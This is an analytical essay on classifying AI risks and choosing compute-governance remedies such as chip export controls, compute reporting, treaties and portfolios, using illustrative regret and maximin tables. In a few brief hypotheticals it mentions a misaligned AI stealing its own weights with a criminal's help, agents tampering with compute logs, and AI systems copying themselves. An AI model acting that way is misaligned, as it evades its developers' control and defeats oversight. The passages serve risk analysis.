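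Many of the replies were about the word "accident". Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, pointed out that people are often blamed for accidents, and that the official inquiry into the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame. But Byrnes agreed that the two categories leave something out. If two countries each used AI to try to win a war and everyone died in the crossfire, both systems would have done roughly what their owners wanted, and neither country would have to be a malicious actor in the usual sense.

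Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, treat structure as a perspective that can apply to any risk, and conclude that it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. If researchers release a language model because their reputations depend on publishing, and someone uses it for mass misinformation, the result is misuse with a structural cause. Clarke later found sorting harms into the three categories more confusing than helpful. One could call a harm an accident if it came mostly from incompetence, misuse if mostly from malice, and structural if mostly from incentives, but Clarke thought it unclear what "mostly" would mean.

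A comment on the same article instead recommends a scale from law, which runs from intended harm through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to accidents that nobody could have expected. This scale suits the threshold laws rather well, because duties to test and report can change a developer's place on it. A company can say it did not know about a danger if it has never tested the model, but not if it has sent a regulator test results that reveal the danger.

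The categories may still help people design a remedy, even if they do not determine which one to choose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that Dafoe co-authored, groups risks by the kind of response they need, and states that the groups overlap and leave some risks out. It divides what others call accidents into misalignment, where a system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, and mistakes, where the system does not know it is causing harm. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well against mistakes. Misalignment also calls for the precautions a company would take against an untrustworthy employee. If a misaligned system recruited a criminal to help steal its own weights, Shah and colleagues would combine the measures against misalignment with those against misuse.

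Their reasoning applies to a log of what a company's chips have computed. A company worried only about mistakes could let its own AI agents keep the log. If one of those agents might be misaligned, the company needs a copy that the agent cannot edit. If rival states are relying on the log to check a treaty, neither will trust a copy that only the other controls. All three categories therefore call for a log, but they imply different ways of building it.

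Structural risks also affect who has to act. Shah and colleagues left them out of their technical plan partly because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a single AI developer can do little to create.

### When denial makes the race worse

A measure that reduces one kind of risk can increase another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, describe an example from alignment research. Many techniques for making AI systems do what people want could also make them more useful to people who want to cause serious harm. They think developers could in principle align a system without increasing misuse, but that many current techniques probably increase it.

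The best-known conflict in compute governance is between denying China chips and reducing the pressure to race. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* replies to Zilan Qian's argument that Americans damage safety work with China by describing export controls as AI safety. The reply accepts that controls make cooperation somewhat harder, but notes that some joint work on safety frameworks has succeeded while they were in force, often through organisations unconnected to the controls. It adds that Chinese companies and officials have their own reasons to avoid a catastrophe. It ranks controls with cooperation above controls alone, and controls alone above cooperation alone.

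That ranking assumes that fewer chips in China make the world safer even if relations get worse. The same assumption is more plausible for countries that have not yet entered the race. The Carnegie Endowment describes a worry that exports of large clusters and model weights could turn a race between two countries into one among three or four, leaving everyone less time for testing. Refusing chips to a possible fourth competitor may keep it out. China is already competing, so refusal can slow it but probably won't stop it.

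Denying China compute could also make a later treaty harder. If it pushed China into building a separate chip industry, inspectors would have two supply chains to watch, and the United States might already have used up its influence over Chinese compute to gain a temporary lead.

Making denial conditional could reduce the conflict. The Carnegie Endowment describes a "strategy of leverage", in which the United States would trade access to its technology for concessions, and says the strategy's supporters include people who want international safety standards. Applied to China, this might mean offering chips in return for inspections of large training runs. The current rules include no such exchange. However, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It criticises both the Biden and Trump administrations for treating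 them as a prize without thinking enough about how AI might develop beyond its current abilities.

### When restriction concentrates power

Restricting compute also leaves fewer people in control of powerful AI. Suppose one organisation in a thousand would use a given model for mass murder. If 10,000 organisations have it, about ten would do so. If only five have it, the chance that any would is about 0.5%. But those five would have far more power over everyone else, and people who seek that much power are not a random sample of the population.

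Sastry and colleagues warn that companies might influence regulators to protect themselves from competition, and that governments that centralised power in the past have suppressed dissent and made poor economic decisions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that control over access could stifle academic and open-source research, and that an oppressive government could misuse a chip registry. The people permitted to use the most compute might then be the most able to misuse it.

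Much of this concentration exists already. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, and NVIDIA had 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that control over computation was fairly widely distributed, which is not true of AI compute now. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) traces the pattern to high fixed costs. A company with more compute can build better models, which attract more customers, whose payments buy more compute. Researchers without such resources often cannot reproduce or challenge what the leading companies say about their models.

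Leaving compute unregulated would therefore not keep power dispersed. As *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, the properties that make compute easy for governments to control also make it easy for companies to control. Wide access does not guarantee safety either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the consequences of concentration or diffusion depend on whether anyone can hold the people in charge accountable, contest their decisions and correct their mistakes.

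The objection is strongest against rules that decide who may have compute, such as MIRI's treaty and the export controls. It is much weaker against the American threshold laws, which put their heaviest duties on the largest companies. Making the most powerful companies disclose what they are doing can help others restrain them, provided the regulator is independent enough to use the information.

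### Guardrails and their limits

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails against these dangers:

- Leave out small amounts of AI compute and chips that are not for AI. They estimate that AI chips for data centres were less than 1% of all high-end chips made in 2022.
- Protect privacy, for example with technology that tells a regulator only whether a computation followed the rules.
- Control compute in advance only where the harm could be too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.
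- Review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.
- Set legal limits on regulators' powers, and provide for judicial review, whistle-blower protection and public reports.

Exempting small amounts of compute from controls is the guardrail that would do the most to protect ordinary people, but it would also put the misuse that needs the least compute beyond the reach of compute governance. Sastry and colleagues accept this and say that other policies will have to deal with such misuse. Someone who supports compute controls mainly to stop criminals would lose a good deal from the exemption, while someone worried about frontier accidents would lose very little.

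The condition about irreparable harm would be hard to enforce. Sastry and colleagues include risks to national security among the harms that can justify advance controls, but American officials have already cited national security both to tighten chip controls and to loosen them. The condition would therefore not constrain officials much unless they also had to explain which harm they expect and how the rule would prevent it. Annual reviews could force them to explain this, but could also give companies a yearly chance to lobby for higher limits.

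Judicial review and public reports mainly protect people within the country that makes the rules. Chip controls also affect people elsewhere, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that countries in the "Compute Desert" have little prospect of using compute to influence AI. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) would give civil society organisations seats on the bodies that oversee hardware controls, with access to audit logs and the right to challenge decisions before independent reviewers. It also calls for open technical standards, so that no single company or country controls the system. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence falls far short of these proposals, since one company runs it for American audits.

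These safeguards would make compute controls harder to abuse, but they would do little about the race. An American court's power to review the rules is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials.

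## Choosing remedies when the main source of risk is unknown

Nobody knows whether misuse, accidents or structural pressures will be the main source of danger from AI. One response is to prefer measures that would help in each case. This is perhaps the best general argument for broad compute governance, such as reporting. A safeguard aimed at bioterrorists is of little use if the threat is a misaligned model, but a regulator who can see large training runs has useful information either way. The strength of the argument depends on what "help in each case" means, and on whether a broad measure could fail for reasons unrelated to the source of risk.

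### Robust decision making and its use in AI policy

The argument comes from robust decision making, a method from the research organisation RAND. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) wanted planners to look for near-term actions that would work across a vast range of futures, instead of asking what the long-term future will bring. They were writing about deep uncertainty, where decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works or how likely the outcomes are.

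In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe an early application to climate policy. The analysts simulated an economy's energy use and compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and the two together. They chose 1,611 plausible combinations of the uncertain quantities, then focused on the five quantities that mattered most. For each resulting future, they calculated each policy's regret, which is how much worse it performed than the best available policy. The combined policy was better when severe climate damage and departures from standard economic assumptions were both at least moderately likely. Finally, they searched for futures outside the sample in which the recommended policy would fail.

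*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* defines a robust strategy as one with small regret across a wide range of plausible futures. When the odds are well known, Lempert and colleagues think people should instead choose the option with the best expected result.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends the same method for frontier AI. It argues that policies built on contested forecasts lead either to gridlock, because people cannot agree on the assumptions, or to overconfidence. Most other writers on AI policy use a looser version without simulations. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends that policymakers prefer measures that stay helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions prove wrong. It regards catastrophic misalignment as speculative. Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, takes that danger far more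 seriously but proposes a very similar criterion, and includes compute tracking and third-party testing among eleven priorities. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, would begin by gathering information and building government expertise because these should be useful in many futures.

People with very different forecasts agree on visibility, which is some evidence that it is robust. They disagree about denying chips to China. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. They estimate that these could raise the American compute advantage from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold and add several months to a lead of about eight months. They want the extra time to manage risks and the leverage to negotiate. *AI as Normal Technology* rejects export controls as brittle and warns that limiting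 who can build powerful AI would concentrate the market. Both papers test the same measure for robustness but reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what it would do.

### Three measures and several rules

Even people who agree about what each measure would do can disagree about which one is robust. The table below uses invented numbers, in points of risk averted, for three measures that cost the same. The safeguard might be compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. Chip denial scores negatively under structural risk because it could make the race worse.

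| Measure | If misuse dominates | If accidents dominate | If structural risk dominates | Average at equal odds | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute reporting | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 5 |
| Targeted misuse safeguard | 8 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 | 1 | 2 |
| Chip denial | 4 | 2 | −2 | 1.3 | −2 | 5 |

If officials have no reason to think one source of risk is more likely than another, they might give all three equal odds and choose the remedy with the best average. The safeguard has the best average, but only narrowly. If *p* is the chance that misuse dominates, the safeguard averts 8*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 7*p*, points on average. This exceeds reporting's 3 points when *p* is above 2/7, or about 29%, and equal odds put *p* at about 33%.

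Another rule, maximin, is to choose the measure with the best worst case. Here that is reporting, which averts 3 points whatever happens. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) recommends maximin for AI, arguing that regulators often have to act on catastrophic risks before anyone can quantify them.

A measure's regret is how far it falls short of the best choice, and minimax regret means choosing the measure whose largest regret is smallest. Reporting's regret is largest if misuse dominates, because it would avert 3 points when the best choice would avert 8. The safeguard's regret is never more than 2 points, so it is best under this rule.

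Officials could also set a minimum acceptable score and count the cases in which each measure reaches it, an approach known as satisficing. If the minimum is 2 points, reporting succeeds in all three cases, chip denial in two and the safeguard in one. Chip denial then ranks above the safeguard, although its average is much lower. If the minimum is 4 points, reporting never succeeds. The definition in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* also requires judgement, because someone has to decide how much regret is "small". The safeguard passes in every case if the limit is 2 points, but if the limit is 1, it passes in only one case and reporting passes in two.

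McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, found the same kind of disagreement in real planning problems, including Adelaide's water supply and the management of Lake Como in Italy. They traced it to three choices: what to measure (performance, regret or success against a threshold), which futures to count, and how to combine the results. A planner who averages over all futures accepts more risk than a cautious one who looks mainly at the bad futures.

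A description of compute reporting as "robust" should therefore state the decision rule used. Maximin is easiest to defend when the worst outcome would be irreversible, as extinction would. But it ranks measures only by their worst case, so it would favour one that averts 3 points in every case over one that averts 2.9 in one case and 100 in the others. It also gives little guidance if both action and inaction could end in catastrophe. Winter and Bullock point out that powerful AI might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, in which case restricting it could also be catastrophic.

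Minimax regret has a stranger weakness, which is that the best choice can depend on options nobody takes. Suppose someone proposes a safeguard against accidents that would avert 8 points if accidents dominated and 1 point otherwise. The misuse safeguard's largest regret rises from 2 to 7, because officials who chose it would now forgo the 8 points if accidents dominated. The new safeguard's largest regret is also 7, and chip denial's is 6. Reporting's stays at 5, so reporting becomes the best choice even though its effects have not changed.

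Equal odds are no more neutral, since they depend on how people divide up the same danger. Google DeepMind's researchers split accidents into mistakes and misalignment. If officials did the same and gave the four sources equal odds, the chance that misuse dominates would fall to 25% and the safeguard's average to 2.75, below reporting's. If they instead split misuse into crimes by small groups and attacks by states, and the safeguard worked equally well against both, its average would rise to 4.5.

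Mogensen and Thorstad raise a general form of this problem. Counting the futures in which a policy does well seems to treat each future as equally likely, even though the method is meant for people who cannot assign probabilities. They think the method's defenders may have an answer. They also ask why anyone should settle for "good enough", and suggest an analogy with approval voting, in which voters approve every candidate they find acceptable and the candidate with the most approvals wins. The analogy could justify counting acceptable results, but officials would still have to decide which futures to count.

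The scores matter at least as much as the rule. A score of 3 for reporting under structural risk is generous, since the American threshold laws do little about that risk. If the score were 1, reporting's worst case would be no better than the safeguard's. Chip denial's score of −2 is just as debatable. Someone who agrees with Fist and colleagues might change it to +2, which would give chip denial a better worst case than the safeguard, though still not as good as reporting's.

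### How compute measures can fail together

The table varies the source of risk but assumes that every measure keeps working. A single cause can disable several protections at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, one tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators. Compute measures have a similar weakness because they all depend on chips being scarce, traceable and necessary for dangerous AI.

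Suppose a government has five compute measures, each with a 20% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all five is about 0.03%. If a shared cause always makes them fail together, the chance is 20%, the same as with only one measure.

This can reverse the result in the table. If compute stopped being a useful way to find or control dangerous AI, reporting would avert nothing, whichever source of risk dominated. DNA screening would still avert 8, 1 or 1 points, depending on the source. Once officials count this possibility, DNA screening has the better worst case, at 1 point compared with 0 for reporting.

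At least three things could cause such a failure, and they affect different measures. Cheaper training would make reporting less effective against misuse sooner than against accidents at the frontier, because the largest runs would still be visible. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep up.

A rival supply of chips would mainly weaken export controls, limits on remote access and checks built into NVIDIA's products. It would affect California's reporting law much less, because an American developer that trained on the rival's chips would still have to report. Inspectors checking compliance with a treaty could also adapt to a second supplier if its government cooperated.

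Political reversal ended the AI Diffusion Rule, and it can also stop a measure that is fairly uncontroversial and easy to comply with. The Biden administration had earlier proposed making developers report safety tests and security measures to the Bureau of Industry and Security. By Winter and Bullock's account, this would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. AI companies asked for changes but did not object to the basic idea. Some conservatives objected to the proposal's legal basis, the Defense Production Act, and the Bureau abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

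A law passed by Congress would be harder to reverse, and laws in several states or countries would be unlikely to all be repealed at once. But a compute threshold that a new president cannot easily remove is also hard for officials to update, so it can become outdated as training gets cheaper. This conflicts with *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), which recommends rules that respond quickly to changing conditions.

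### One broad measure or a portfolio

Officials can split the budget among several measures. Suppose there were three specialised safeguards, each averting 8 points if its own source of risk dominated and 1 point otherwise. If officials spent a third of the budget on each, and the benefits were proportional to spending, they would avert (8 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3, or about 3.3, points whichever source dominated. That is better than reporting in every case, so under these assumptions the portfolio would rank at least as high as reporting by all the rules above.

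The comparison assumes that an equally good specialised remedy exists for structural risk, which is doubtful. The most direct remedy is an agreement between rivals, which no government can secure alone. If spending on diplomacy averted only 3 points even when structural risk dominated, the portfolio would avert 1.7 points in that case and 2.8 on average. Reporting would then have a better average and a better worst case than the portfolio. Benefits may also not be proportional to spending, since a third of the money needed for a treaty inspectorate might fund no useful inspections.

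Mixing broad and specialised measures can also lower the largest regret. Spending three-quarters of the budget on the misuse safeguard in the table and a quarter on reporting would reduce it to 1.5 points, less than for either measure alone. In practice, reporting is so cheap that officials could probably add it to a serious programme against misuse without giving up much.

A portfolio of remedies protects against common-mode failure only if the remedies depend on different things. Fist and colleagues combine compute measures with DNA screening, an $80 million-a-year system for detecting new pathogens, and a national effort to find and patch flaws in open-source software. The last three would still work if Huawei matched NVIDIA or if training became ten times cheaper. But many of the 23 recommendations need Congress or a federal agency to act, so one hostile or paralysed government could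 block many of them.

Remedies in a portfolio can also work against each other. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that promoting open models would reduce the concentration of power but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Restricting access to powerful AI would have the opposite effects. A government that paid developers to publish strong models while limiting who could train them might gain less from both policies together than from either alone. When remedies conflict in this way, it is better to find out which danger is greater than to split the budget.

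The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* favours wider defences over restrictions on AI companies, but acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to invest in such defences. A rule for a few AI developers is also easier to justify than reforms throughout society, so a legislature may pass a broad compute measure even where a portfolio of remedies would be better.

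### The value of finding out

Reporting could also be worthwhile for what officials learn from it. Decision analysts measure the value of information by how much it improves a later choice. In the table, officials who must choose when the three sources of risk are equally likely can avert 3.3 points on average. If they knew the main source in advance, they would choose the safeguard if it was misuse and reporting if it was not, and would avert an average of (8 + 3 + 3) ÷ 3, or about 4.7 points. Perfect information would therefore be worth about 1.3 points.

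Knowing the main source of risk would be worth more if officials had a strong remedy for each source. With three specialised safeguards, they could always choose the right one and avert 8 points, 4.7 more than by guessing. Information that identified the main source correctly half the time would still raise the average to 4.5 points. But if waiting for it reduced the benefit by a quarter, they would avert only 3.4 points, almost the same as by guessing immediately.

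Several writers have used a version of this argument to support transparency laws. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had supported transparency first because early legislation might impose pointless duties while missing the most important risks. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns against postponing such laws for lack of evidence, since the laws would help produce that evidence. Winter and Bullock add that agencies need years to recruit experts and learn to handle sensitive information, so starting only once the danger is obvious would probably be too late.

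Compute reports would reveal some of the three sources of risk better than others. Incident reports and safety tests could show that developers were losing control of their models. Records of how companies use their chips could show whether competition was drawing compute away from safety work. A criminal group running an open-weight model on a few rented chips would appear in none of these. *AI as Normal Technology* notes how little anyone knows about how malicious people use AI. Officials who relied on compute reports could easily conclude that accidents were the main problem just because the reports covered them.

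Compute reporting would be one of several sources of evidence about AI risk, and evidence about misuse has to come from the others. *AI policy should prioritize visibility into trajectories* suggests that hospitals could screen patients with unusual illnesses for artificial viruses, and that cloud companies could watch for AI systems copying themselves. Early signs of structural risk might come from diplomats or intelligence agencies.

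A common objection to visibility measures is that information prevents no harm unless someone can act on it. The scoring is consistent with this, since information is worth zero points if officials could do nothing about what they learned or would do the same thing regardless. The 3 points for reporting in the table therefore assume some response, such as a developer fixing a fault because outsiders might notice it, or a regulator demanding changes.

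Reporting duties do not always produce information. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, perhaps because the scope of the duty was unclear. Governments also need staff who can understand the reports they receive. Fist and colleagues want the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to have at least $84 million a year and direct access to senior officials.

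Even with staff and money, the government could not stop a dangerous training run. Winter and Bullock want agencies to have flexible powers, but they deliberately leave out a large expansion of emergency powers because a government could abuse them. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which officials appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company over a contract negotiation. They accept that stronger regulation may become necessary if severe dangers appear. In the United States, that would probably take an act of Congress. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so the government could get the power to act long after the first signs of danger.
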